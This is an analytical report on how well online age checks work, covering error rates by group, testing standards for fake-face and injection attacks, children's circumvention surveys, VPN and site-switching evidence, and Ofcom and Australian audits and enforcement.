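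Websites can also raise the challenge age for everyone. When Hanaoka and colleagues raised it from 25 to 28, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 who passed Yoti's latest entry fell from 5.6% to 1.4%, and the share of boys fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. Girls were still nearly five times as likely to pass, but the gap between the two rates shrank from 4.8 percentage points to 1.1. The share of adults aged 18 to 71 who needed the fallback rose from 9.2% to 15.2%, and these included men, even though it was mostly girls who had wrongly passed.

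Separate challenge ages for men and women would partly avoid this problem but would probably be illegal in Britain. Under the Equality Act 2010, a business that treats customers worse because of their sex or race commits direct discrimination, which it generally cannot justify. A single challenge age that disadvantages one group may be indirect discrimination, but the law allows it if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's highest court was similarly strict in 2011, when it ruled against charging men and women different insurance premiums even where their average risks differ.

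Setting different challenge ages for different groups also has practical problems, because the site would have to ask for each visitor's sex or ethnicity, or let software guess it. A 17-year-old girl who knew that boys faced a lower challenge age could say she was a boy. Retraining the model to judge girls' ages correctly would achieve the same result with one challenge age for everyone.

Offering other methods, such as a banking check, helps adults whom the software wrongly blocks. It doesn't stop a girl whose age the software estimates as 25, because she passes without needing another method. If a product wrongly passes too many people in one group, the site has to tighten the face check, replace it or ask everyone for other proof.

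### Collecting the evidence

A pornography site that tried to compare errors between groups of its own users would need to know their ethnicity, sex and true age. Few visitors would want the site to hold this information, and a leak could be very damaging. British data protection law gives ethnicity data special protection, although under certain conditions it allows organisations to use such data to monitor equality.

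Using software to guess users' ethnicity would avoid asking them, but it would create another sensitive record and make the comparison less accurate. Suppose the true error rates in two equally large groups are 5% and 10%, and the software assigns 10% of each group to the other, regardless of whether the age check misjudges them. The measured rates would be 5.5% and 9.5%, so the difference would look smaller than it is.

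Most of the comparison should therefore take place in a laboratory, with volunteers who agree to provide the information. Children would also need their parents' consent. The laboratory can publish error rates for each group without passing anyone's details to a website. Tests with ordinary phones and in poor lighting would show whether the differences between groups grow outside ideal conditions.

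A small website can reasonably rely on its supplier's tests, since it could never recruit thousands of teenagers itself. But it has little basis for judging a supplier's claim that a product is fair unless the supplier also provides the error rates and the number of people tested in each group.

In its 2026 report, Ofcom urges services to check their suppliers regularly. If a supplier has entered NIST's evaluation, a service can start with the free published results by sex and region of birth, then ask whether it is buying the version NIST tested. It should also ask for both error rates for each group at its own challenge age, because a product with similar error rates across groups at 25 may not have them at 21.

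## Measuring circumvention

The error rates discussed so far describe people who show the camera their own faces. A teenager trying to get past an age check may instead hold up a picture of an adult, borrow a passport or find another website. People use the term "circumvention rate" for at least three different measurements of this behaviour.

| Measurement | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
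| Spoofing rate | Fakes that the software accepts | All the fakes that testers present in a laboratory |
| Defeat rate | Children who get past a check | All the children who face one |
| Access rate | Children who reach the content by any route | All children, or all who look for it |

Suppose 1,000 teenagers go looking for pornography. Of these, 400 find sites without checks, 100 avoid the checks with a VPN, and 500 face a check. Among those 500, 100 try to fool the camera, making 300 attempts in total. Fifteen teenagers get in, and the rest of the 500 give up. The spoofing rate is 5% (15 of 300 attempts), the defeat rate is 3% (15 of 500 teenagers) and the access rate is 51.5% (515 of 1,000 teenagers). If the supplier made its software impossible to fool, the access rate would fall only to 50%.

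Ofcom uses "circumvention" for tricking a check and "bypassing" for avoiding one, but many surveys combine the two.

### Laboratory tests of fake faces

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether a system can detect a photograph, mask, screen or other fake in front of the camera. Testers prepare several types of fake and present each type many times. For each type, they calculate

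attack error rate = fakes accepted as real / fakes presented.

Testers keep the types of fake separate because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose they try five types 100 times each, and the software catches every fake of four types but misses 30 of the 100 fakes of the fifth type. The average error rate is only 6%, but anyone who knows which type works will succeed 30% of the time. Suppliers told Ofcom that tricks like this spread quickly through social media posts.

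Testers also measure how often the software mistakes real people for fakes.

The standard sets no maximum for either rate. Laboratories and certification schemes choose their own pass marks and often grade attacks by the time, money and skill they require. A customer who sees "ISO/IEC 30107-3" on a certificate therefore needs to know which fakes the laboratory tried, how often it tried them and how many worked. Even if the software caught all 150 fakes of one type, its true error rate for that type could be about 2%.

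An age check is easier to fool than face recognition, where an impostor has to resemble a particular person. A picture of almost any 40-year-old will get past an age estimator, so liveness detection has to stop nearly all such pictures by itself.

In an injection attack, software on the device replaces the camera's signal with a recorded or computer-generated video. Tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3 don't cover this because they involve presenting a fake object to the camera. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, covers injection attacks. Testers combine different ways of inserting a video with different kinds of fake video, and count how many attempts the system accepts.

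A pass covers only the version, devices and attacks that the laboratory tested, and it can go out of date as tools for making fake videos improve. A pass for a phone app may also be weak evidence of how well the same supplier's check works in a web browser, because a browser has less control over the camera.

Neither kind of test covers a real adult who completes the check for a child. If a girl's adult brother looks into the camera for her, the liveness software correctly detects a live face and the age software correctly classifies him as an adult, but the website still lets in a child.

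A product that does well in the laboratory can also fail because a website installs it badly. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined the checks on adult websites in several European countries and found none that reliably withstood realistic attacks. Websites often installed the checks in ways that made them trivial to bypass. This is good evidence that people can beat the checks, but researchers are probably more skilled and patient than most 14-year-olds, so it doesn't show how many children do.

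Of the 29 services in Ofcom's sample that used face estimation, 25 said they had the basic protection, liveness detection. Two others asked for video selfies, which Ofcom accepts as a form of liveness detection, and the remaining two were considering adding liveness detection. Ofcom may be too generous about video selfies, since a child could submit a video of an adult unless software checks that the recording is live. Few of the services could show that they had systematically tested how well their checks worked after launch.

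### Retry limits and repeat checks

Even a low spoofing rate gives little protection if a child can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

If a user has a 2% chance of getting past an age check on each independent attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 6% after three attempts, 18% after ten and 64% after 50. Someone who keeps rewording a request to get it past an AI misuse filter has a similar advantage.

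Retries also help children who use no tricks, because the software's estimate changes slightly from one picture to the next. With the imaginary face estimator from earlier sections and a challenge age of 21, someone aged 17 and a half has an 8% chance of passing on one attempt. Suppose most of the software's error is fixed for each person, with a standard deviation of 2.3 years across people, and the rest varies between pictures, with a standard deviation of one year. If the site allows five attempts, the chance of passing rises to about 16%. Lowering the challenge age from 21 to 20 would have the same effect.

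Three services told Ofcom that they limited retries, one made users wait between attempts, and 11 withdrew a method after repeated failures. So at most 15 of the 32 services in the sample described any such restriction. More services should have one, since it would be a small burden and most adults over 30 would pass a face check on the first attempt.

A service that limits retries needs a good alternative method, because an adult with a poor camera may also use up every attempt. Two services in Ofcom's sample gave some users who had failed a check no option except to try the same method again. This helps a persistent child, but a young-looking adult may never get in. Limits are also hard to enforce on sites without accounts, where a visitor can start again in a new browser. A supplier could recognise the same face across attempts, but only by keeping biometric data about people who had failed.

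Most services in the sample check each user once and store the result with the account. A child who later borrows the account never faces a check. A second check would catch the child, unless the adult who owns the account helps again.

Repeat checks are less useful when the first check simply misjudged the user's age. In the example above, about 60% of the 17-and-a-half-year-olds who passed the first check would also pass a second one, because most of the error would recur. Frequent checks would also annoy adults and require the supplier to process more pictures of their faces. Ofcom sensibly suggests that services consider triggers for a repeat check, such as a new login or suspicious behaviour. Three services already used such triggers.

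### What children admit to

In a survey for Ofcom between November 2025 and February 2026, 16% of children aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get round strict age checks, such as face scans and photo ID, and 5% said they had done so in the past 12 months. Some children answered online and others face to face.

Other surveys have produced much higher figures. The online safety charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16, and a third said they had bypassed an age check in the past two months (Farrant, 2026, *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*). In DSIT's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), 39% of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 surveyed in May 2026 said they had got round a check at least once.

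| Survey | Ages | What the children said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, media use | 13–17 | Got round a strict check in the past year | 5% |
| Ofcom, VPNs | 11–17 | Used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features for older people | 5% |
| Internet Matters, in Farrant | 9–16 | Bypassed an age check in the past two months | About 33% |
| DSIT | 11–17 | Ever got round any age check | 39% |

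Much of the difference comes from what counts as an age check. DSIT included tick boxes and requests for a date of birth, which Ofcom does not accept as age assurance for pornography. AVPA, the trade association for age-check suppliers, points out in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the most common way around age checks in the Internet Matters survey was entering a false date of birth, which 13% of the children reported. The association has an interest in defending its members' products, but it is right that a child who enters a false date of birth hasn't got past a face scan.

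DSIT's results allow a rough estimate of how many children get around strict checks. About 24% of all the children had pretended to be someone old enough to pass. Of these, 11% had used a relative's ID, 5% someone else's ID, and 6% altered pictures or a disguise. Some may have used more than one of these methods, so the total is at most about 5% of all the children, close to Ofcom's figure.

But only 45% of the children in DSIT's survey had ever encountered a strict check, so the share of those children who defeated one by these methods could be as high as 12%. This figure is more useful for judging the checks, because children who have never encountered one cannot have defeated it. Nearly three quarters of the children who tried to get round some kind of check succeeded, since 53% had tried and 39% had succeeded.

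These surveys may still understate circumvention. Ofcom warns that children may not want to admit it to a researcher. In DSIT's survey, most children answered after a parent had completed some questions and handed over the device, and a child whose parent is still in the room has a reason to lie. DSIT could test for this by comparing the answers of the 568 16- and 17-year-olds who received the survey through a parent with those of the 217 who answered it directly. Children may also not think of a parent's help as getting round a check, and a 17-year-old whom the software mistook for an adult has no circumvention to report.

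Ofcom's 5% figure also covers months before the British duty to protect children from pornography and other harmful content on social media took effect on 25 July 2025. Only about three to seven of the 12 months the children were asked about came after that date. Some children may exaggerate to impress people, but the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

### What VPN figures show

Ofcom estimates that the number of people in Britain using VPN phone apps each day rose from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025 to 2.2 million by May 2026. The timing suggests that age checks caused much of the initial increase. But the data don't include users' ages or what they used the apps for, and many of the new users were probably adults who did not want to show a pornography site their face or passport.

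The estimate also depends on who supplies the data. Ofcom's earlier figures, from a different supplier, showed daily use doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November. Anyone relying on them would have concluded that the increase was temporary.

Surveys of children can reveal more about why they use VPNs. In March 2026, Ofcom asked 2,167 children aged 11 to 17 what they had done online, and then whether they had used a VPN to do it. A quarter had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features for older people. In DSIT's survey, 7% of all children said they used VPNs to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. The most common reason for using a VPN was privacy, and 43% of children who used one said a parent paid for it. A regulator would therefore greatly overestimate circumvention if it counted every child with a VPN.

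Survey results also depend on which children are included. Another Ofcom survey, limited to people who said they had viewed pornography online, found that 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN at some time, compared with 31% in DSIT's survey.

### Moving to sites without checks

A child can avoid a face scan by choosing a different website instead of using a VPN. In DSIT's survey, 53% of children said they had deliberately picked a site, app or game to avoid an age check, including 34% who chose one because its check would be easy to get round.

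Ofcom also tracked children's online activity directly instead of relying on their answers. It recruited 701 British children aged 8 to 14 and installed software that recorded the websites and apps they opened over 28 days. About 8% visited a pornography service. Between them, they visited 257 such services, of which 118 had age checks and 121 (47%) displayed pornography without an age check. The other 18 presumably blocked British visitors.

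The 47% is a share of services, so it doesn't mean that 47% of children found pornography without a check. About 4% of the children in the study visited one of these unchecked services. That is only around 28 children, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 2.5% to 5.5%. One 14-year-old boy visited 25 services, so a few determined children can strongly affect the mix of services visited.

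About 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, and many children seemed to be moving from site to site looking for one that would let them in. The monitoring software recorded any visit of at least one second but could not show whether the child saw pornography. Among the children who visited pornography services, 62% had come directly from a search engine at least once.

Five children visited pornography services both before and after the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more services than before. This suggests that Pornhub's check worked and that some children responded by looking elsewhere, although five children are far too few to estimate how common this is. The study also leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably more likely to look for pornography and better at finding it.

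The best measurements of how people move between sites come from the United States, where 25 states have passed age-check laws since 2023. Pornhub responded to most of these laws by blocking everyone in the state. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from about 550,000 American adults to compare weekly browsing before and after each block with browsing in states where Pornhub was still available.

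Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time on all adult websites fell by only 8%. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions:

- 50 hours were already on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there.
- 30 hours continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours disappeared.

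Judged by Pornhub's traffic alone, the laws would have looked several times more effective than they were. Their biggest weakness was that half of viewing took place on sites that never complied, and a better age check could not have changed that.

The VPN figure is less certain than the others. Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use, so they inferred it from the time people in blocked states continued to spend on restricted sites. Some of that time may have come from visitors reading Pornhub's notice about the block, or from adults who proved their age on other sites, though Brown and colleagues expect both amounts to be small.

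Applying the same split to British children would also be a mistake. The Americans in the data were adults, 87% of the devices were desktop computers, and the records leave out private browsing. Pornhub's block gave adults no way to prove their age, which probably made VPNs more attractive than an age check would. Adults aged 18 to 24 used VPNs more and reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, which might suggest that teenagers would too, but desktop viewing fell further in households with children. Brown and colleagues reasonably conclude that they can't tell whether the laws affected children more or less than adults.

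Other American research found people moving to sites without checks. Brown and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared website traffic in five states with age-check laws and ten without, and found that visitors moved to sites that didn't comply with the laws, while total visits to 24 popular adult sites fell. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, found a similar shift in Google searches, including searches for ways round the laws. Search data don't measure how much people watched, but all three studies found a change in the same direction using different data.

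British traffic figures are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Ofcom found that visits to pornography services fell sharply after the services introduced age checks, while average traffic to a group of 17 unchecked services stayed about the same. Ten of the 17 gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Total visits to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third, although part of that fall may be people who were missing from the data because they used VPNs. Reducing movement to unchecked sites will depend on enforcement against them.

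### Early evidence from Australia

Most Australian teenagers kept using social media after the under-16 ban took effect in December 2025. The eSafety Commissioner studied more than 4,000 families and found that the share of teenagers using it fell only from 86% to 81% in the first three months, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. A smaller study in the medical journal The BMJ surveyed 408 adolescents in New South Wales before the ban and again three months later, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using platforms covered by the law.

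The 80% or more of teenagers in these results may include some who never defeated an age check. The law covers accounts, and a 15-year-old can watch some videos without one. Many platforms also seem to have left existing accounts alone. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 60% of those who had accounts before the ban could still use at least one of those platforms, and that about two thirds of young users said platforms had taken no action over their old accounts.

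A teenager who keeps using her account because the platform has failed to check her age hasn't circumvented a safeguard. Better liveness detection wouldn't stop her unless the platform started checking. Max Planck Society's *Social media* describes teenagers as wilfully bypassing the ban, which may be true of some but doesn't describe this case.

Compliance also seems to have worsened. In surveys of about 970 teenagers aged 13 to 18 in March and April 2026, 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban. By June, only about 6% were. Only 423 of the 792 teenagers surveyed in June had also taken part in April, so the two groups may have differed, but probably not enough to explain such a large fall.

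*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the fall. Teenagers said they would comply only if about two thirds of their peers did, and they considered those who complied less popular. If few teenagers comply at first, even those willing to stop using social media have a reason to return.

A survey taken soon after a ban begins may overstate its long-term effect. Ofcom should measure how many under-16s have accounts on each platform before Britain's social media ban starts, and several times afterwards. It should also ask those who still have accounts whether the platform ever asked them to prove their age, because only those who faced a check can show whether it works.

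## Auditing a system after it is deployed

A regulator assessing how age checks perform on real websites depends on the companies for much of the evidence, and nobody knows the visitors' true ages. Ofcom faced both problems in its 2026 review, which the Online Safety Act required. On 15 December 2025, it sent information notices, which companies must answer by law, to 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. It asked how their age checks worked, what the checks had cost, how the services monitored them and what the results had been up to the end of November. It then compared the answers with evidence from other sources.

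| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Information notices | Settings that outsiders can't see, such as the challenge age | Whether the company's answers are right |
| Visits to sites by Ofcom staff | Whether a site has a check, and where | How often the check is wrong |
| Software on children's devices | Which sites children open, and for how long | What they saw there |
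| Surveys | What children remember doing, and why | Whatever they forgot, missed or hid |
| Traffic estimates | Whether visitors are moving between sites | How old the visitors are |

None of this evidence directly measures the error rate of a live check. People of known age would have to go through the check, as mystery shoppers did in the Australian trial. Ofcom lists no such test among its methods, which is the biggest gap in the review. Ofcom could avoid sending 17-year-olds to a pornography site by requiring the site to provide a copy of its check, with the same settings, that leads to a blank page.

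Ofcom used an unrepresentative sample. It also withheld the services' names when it described their answers, so a parent can't find out which social network seemed to be failing to detect children. The review came out in July 2026, seven months after the notices, and some services had changed their checks by then.

### What the companies' figures show

The 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025 include repeat checks on the same person, so someone who proved their age on three sites counts three times. The total leaves out behaviour-based inference, because continual re-estimates of every user's age would far outnumber the other checks. Monthly checks peaked in August and then declined. Ofcom thinks the decline is probably because many services store the result and don't ask again. The total is good evidence that companies had introduced checks on a large scale, but it doesn't show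 whether the checks worked.

The average pass rate of 57.8% is also hard to interpret because it depends on who takes the check. Suppose a check passes 80% of adults and 5% of children. On a pornography site where 95% of the people checked are adults, about 76% pass. A social network might use the same check only on users it suspects of being children. If 30% of those users are adults, about 28% pass. If the social network's check deteriorates and starts passing 25% of children, its pass rate rises to about 42%, which is still far below the pornography site's.

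Ofcom advises services to track this share and to look into their process if it is particularly high or low. The advice is sensible, but a service will learn more by comparing the share with its own past figures than with those of other services. If the share jumps from 58% to 75% in the week after a software update, while the mix of visitors stays much the same, somebody has probably changed a setting.

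Ofcom could verify some facts without asking the companies. It visited the 100 most popular pornography services and found that 64 had age checks in June 2026, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone. In a wider group of around 200 services, about 90% of the busier ones had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the quieter ones.

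The number of top 100 sites with age checks has fallen since January 2026. Ofcom attributes this to the growing popularity of sites without checks, which push sites with checks out of the top 100. The count can therefore fall even if no site removes its check. An auditor should also follow a fixed list of sites, to distinguish changes in sites' use of checks from changes in their popularity.

Visits also show where the check appears. Of the 118 pornography services with checks that children opened in Ofcom's device-monitoring study, 45% showed a blank page until the visitor passed. Another 39% showed blurred pictures first, 14% showed clear pictures that were meant to be non-pornographic, and 2% let a video play until shortly before the nudity. Children spent longest on sites with clear pictures. They may only have been browsing the previews, so this doesn't prove that they got past the check.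 But even if the check works, a site that shows previews can fail by including a pornographic image among them.

### Suppliers, settings and certificates

All but one of the pornography services in the sample relied entirely on outside suppliers for their age checks. Across the whole sample, 13 services told Ofcom that the supplier had tested the product's accuracy, and eight mentioned independent testing or certification. Pornography services in particular tended to leave monitoring to the supplier, through performance dashboards and regular reports.

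A certificate doesn't show whether a website still uses the settings that the laboratory tested. AVPA, the suppliers' trade association, told Ofcom that tricks with fake licences or video game characters typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened a safeguard. Suppliers have an incentive to blame their customers rather than their products, but if AVPA is right, a regulator could prevent more of these tricks by inspecting settings than by commissioning more laboratory tests.

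Ofcom advises services to check their suppliers regularly, including whether they measure the right things and whether anyone has changed an important setting. It was also concerned that some services relied on suppliers' fairness tests without seeing the data behind them.

Some of the assurances that services gave Ofcom are weaker than they sound. Seven services said that they continually tracked measures such as precision, which here would mean the share of people passed as adults who are adults. Nobody knows that share on a live site, so an auditor should ask whose ages the service used to calculate it. Four others said that their face estimation was deterministic, meaning that the same picture always produces the same answer. This is useful in a laboratory, but a teenager who tries again with a new picture may still get a different answer.

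Privacy rules make it harder to check a supplier's past decisions. One pornography service said its face estimation process kept pictures and identity documents for no more than an hour. Deleting the pictures is right, but it means an auditor who arrives in December can't re-examine a decision from August. A supplier could instead keep daily totals of how many people it estimated at each age, together with the software version, the challenge age and whether liveness detection was on. These records need not contain names or pictures, and an auditor could use them to see when a setting changed and how many users it affected.

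A service could also pay a few adults to try its live check every month, sometimes by holding up a photograph. These would be far too few tests to measure an error rate, but if the check accepted a photograph, the service would know something was wrong.

### What appeals can reveal

Appeals are one of the few ways to learn about wrongful blocks on a live site. Fifteen services told Ofcom they had an appeal process involving customer support or manual review. Another 15 let users try a different method. Only six of the 32 services supplied figures on how many appeals they had upheld.

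Even complete appeal figures would need careful interpretation. Suppose a site wrongly blocks 1,000 adults, 50 of them appeal and the site upholds 40 of the appeals. The 80% success rate is a warning that the check often blocks adults, but the auditor learns nothing about the 950 who never appealed. Visitors to a pornography site have little reason to appeal when they can easily use another site, whereas someone locked out of a paid dating account probably will appeal. Few appeals may therefore mean either that the check makes few mistakes or that wrongly blocked customers left without appealing.

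Ofcom tells services to record how many appeals they receive and uphold, and to find the cause if they uphold a high proportion. A service could lower this proportion by rejecting more appeals, so an auditor should re-decide a random sample. The auditor should also ask how many people failed the face check but then passed with a document. Most of these people are adults whom the face check wrongly rejected, and they don't appear in the appeals figures because they never had to appeal.

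### Checking behaviour-based inference

Four of the nine social media services used inference as the first layer of their age checks. They asked users for their age, then used software to look for signs that the answer was false, such as activity on the platform. If the result was inconclusive or a user tried to open restricted content, the service might ask for a face scan or a document.

Ofcom could not test these models directly, so it asked each service how many users the service applied its child protections to, as a proxy for the number it had identified as children. Ofcom compared these figures with its own estimates, based on several sources, of how many children used each service. The services' figures did not consistently match Ofcom's, and in some cases they were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child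 users.

Ofcom acknowledges an important weakness in this comparison. Ofcom's estimates included children who used a service without logging in, while the services generally counted only accounts. Suppose Ofcom estimates that a million children use a platform, 250,000 of whom never log in, and the platform treats 600,000 accounts as children's. The comparison would show a shortfall of 400,000, but only 750,000 of the children have accounts, so the shortfall among account holders is 150,000.

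Two of the four services said they kept sensitive or harmful content from all logged-out users. On those services, logged-out children should have some protection even though the model never identifies them. Ofcom could largely fix the comparison by asking children in its surveys whether they log in and counting only those who do.

Once both totals cover the same children, a shortfall is strong evidence. If *N* children have accounts and the service treats *T* users as children, the number it has missed is at least

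*N* − *T*.

This holds whatever mistakes the model makes, because the service can't have correctly identified more children than the number of users it treats as children. If some of those users are adults, it has missed even more children. Duplicate accounts also make the service look better than it is, because a child with two accounts is counted twice in its figure.

A match between the totals would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a platform has a million children and nine million adults, finds 600,000 of the children and wrongly treats 400,000 adults as children. Its total matches the true number of children, but it has missed 40% of them. Ofcom also expects services to protect users whose age they have not yet determined, so a service that does this could report a large total before its model has identified anyone.

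Many children also give their real age, and the service doesn't need a model to find them. An auditor judging the model needs to know what share of the other children it finds. Suppose 700,000 of a million children are honest and the service protects 760,000 in all. It has protected 76% of the children, but the model has found only 60,000 of the 300,000 who lied, or 20%.

The review gives no figures for any of the four services, so outsiders can't tell whether the shortfalls were 10% or 70%. Ofcom's suspicion is reasonable, but a direct test would be more convincing. Ofcom could recruit children whose ages it had confirmed, with their parents' consent, and require each platform to disclose how it classified their accounts. With 400 children on a platform, the margin of error would be at most five percentage points. Ofcom could report separately on children who had lied about their age, and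 measure how long the platform took to find them, because the model can only work after a child has used the service for a while.

According to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), the web page that introduces the review, services that use inference to meet their duties should switch to a method on Ofcom's list or prove with "reliable and compelling evidence" that their own is highly effective. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, accepts profiling as a way to find under-13s who have slipped past a robust check, but not as a substitute for one. This seems right, since a model that detects half of children is a useful addition to a good check, but on its own would leave the other half of the children on a platform unprotected.

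### The dating apps

Ofcom's evidence on older teenagers and dating apps comes from a panel run by the research company Ipsos, whose members install tracking software on their devices. In May 2025, before the new duties began, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most widely used dating apps. In December, when the apps had age checks, the figure was still 12%, so Ofcom concluded that the checks had made little difference.

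The panel included only 193 people of this age in May and 118 in December, so the two figures represent about 23 and 14 teenagers. If both groups were simple random samples, the margin of error for the change between them would be

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/193 + 0.12 × 0.88/118) ≈ 0.074,

or about seven percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but also with a fall from 12% to about 5%, which would mean that the checks had kept out more than half of the teenagers. Ofcom would need about 360 teenagers in each month for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%.

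This margin is approximate. Ipsos merges the panel with other data in a way that, according to Ofcom, rules out proper confidence intervals. If many of the same teenagers took part in both months, the real margin could be smaller.

The December figure is better evidence that some teenagers were still getting in. Even with a sample of 118 people, the true share who visited was probably between 7% and 19%. Visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app during the month, and a teenager whom an app turns away is unlikely to stay that long. One or two heavy users could have raised the averages, but teenagers might also have got in through gaps the companies themselves reported. Two of the four dating services had no liveness detection, and several used face estimation without a challenge age.

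The dating services also told Ofcom that, between July and November, they identified fewer than 0.04% of checked users as under 18 after the check. All four used reports from other users to find them, and three also used automated detection. The figure could be low because few under-18s got in or because the services caught few of those who did, and neither number is known.

| Under-18s who got in, as a share of users checked | Share of them the service later caught | Share of checked users flagged |
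|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.04% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 4% | 1% | 0.04% |

This figure could result from an excellent age check, or from a bad one on an app that rarely finds underage users afterwards. Ofcom recognises both possibilities. The Ipsos data make an excellent check the less likely explanation, but the sample is too small to determine which row of the table is closest to the truth.

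An auditor could estimate how many children are on the app by comparing the two ways of finding them. Suppose users correctly report 200 under-18s in a month, the software finds 300, and 30 are on both lists. Users have found 10% of the children the software found. If they have also found about 10% of all the children on the app, there are about 2,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. The estimate will be too low if both methods find the same obvious cases, such as profiles that mention school, but it would still be much more informative than the 0.04%. The service would not have to leave reported children on the app, because it could run the software on their past activity after removing them.

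### Enforcement in Britain

Ofcom has concentrated its enforcement on pornography. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had either added age checks or blocked British visitors. It had fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. The fines ranged from £50,000 for Itai Tech to £1.35 million for 8579 LLC. The 73% is encouraging, but Ofcom would still have to test the new checks to find out how many children they stop.

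On 4 September, Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. The site has since introduced checks. On 27 November, Ofcom fined the provider of Porntrex £285,000 for failing to use highly effective checks and failing to answer a request, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom fined Cyberitic, another company in its investigation of pornography sites, the same day.

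The difference between £700,000 and £30,000 could encourage companies to withhold information. That company gained nothing by staying silent, because Ofcom can see for itself that a site has no age check. But Ofcom may not be able to see that a site has set its challenge age at 18 or turned off liveness detection. A company might rationally refuse to answer if the penalty for silence is much smaller than the penalty for what its answer would reveal. It might also answer falsely. Ofcom (2025) investigated both the age checks on the pornography site Xgroovy and whether its provider had answered an information notice accurately.

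Fines can also lead a company to comply even if it does not pay them. AVS Group, which Ofcom had fined £1 million, missed the deadline for its main penalties, and Ofcom was considering how to recover the money. But Ofcom had also imposed daily penalties that would continue until AVS complied, and the company equipped all 18 sites under investigation with checks that could be highly effective.

The Xgroovy and Porntrex cases each took about a year. A case about a check that exists but makes too many mistakes could take longer, because Ofcom has set no maximum error rate and would first have to measure the check's error rate on the live site.

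The investigation into Aylo's device-level checks may show how Ofcom handles a less obvious case. Aylo's site Pornhub stopped accepting new British users in February 2026. According to the technology news site 404 Media, it reopened in May to people with an up-to-date iPhone or iPad, relying on Apple's age check, but not to visitors using Windows or Android. Ofcom said it would scrutinise the arrangement (Figueiredo, 2026, *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*).

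On 23 September, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether Aylo had met its duty to prevent children from encountering pornography. According to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *UK watchdog opens probe into Pornhub age checks* (2026), Ofcom was concerned that children might be getting in despite the age checks.

The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) had already criticised the arrangement in *Pornhub's access for Apple users in the UK* (2026), arguing that Pornhub doesn't check the user itself and can't know whether the adult who proved their age to Apple is the one now using the device. AVPA's members would lose business if websites relied on Apple, but the objection is serious. Suppose Apple's check wrongly clears 1% of 17-year-olds, and 10% of 17-year-olds can use a parent's or older sibling's device. If the two are independent, about 11% can get in, although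 the check is 99% accurate for this age group. To judge Aylo's system, Ofcom needs to know how often children use adults' devices as well as how accurate Apple's check is.

### What Australia found

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has been auditing platforms' compliance with the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Its first report, *Social media minimum age*, published in March 2026, drew on platforms' answers to compulsory notices, public reports and a survey. It raised concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The other five large platforms covered by the ban (Reddit, X, Kick, Threads and Twitch) were not under investigation, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*.

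eSafety found that platforms had invited children who had already said they were under 16 to take a new age check, and had let them repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Both practices are especially risky with face estimation. In the Australian trial, products without a buffer admitted 73% of 15-year-olds on average, so inviting a 15-year-old to take such a check often amounts to letting her keep her account. Parents also had trouble reporting underage accounts, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions*.

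An investigator can find these faults in the design of the process without estimating an error rate. One test account is enough to discover that a platform allows unlimited attempts.

### Why removed accounts are a poor measure

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15. A child with accounts on three platforms counts three times, and some accounts were probably duplicates, abandoned or used by someone older.

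The total also leaves out the accounts that platforms missed and those that children opened afterwards. The table shows two imaginary platforms.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Underage accounts before the ban | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Accounts removed | 800,000 | 150,000 |
| New underage accounts since | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Underage accounts now | 500,000 | 60,000 |

Platform A has removed more than five times as many accounts as Platform B, but it still has 50% of its pre-ban number of underage accounts, compared with 30% for B. If A now removes its 300,000 new accounts, its removal total will look even better, although it should not have let children open them. A platform that had kept children out from the start would have no underage accounts to remove.

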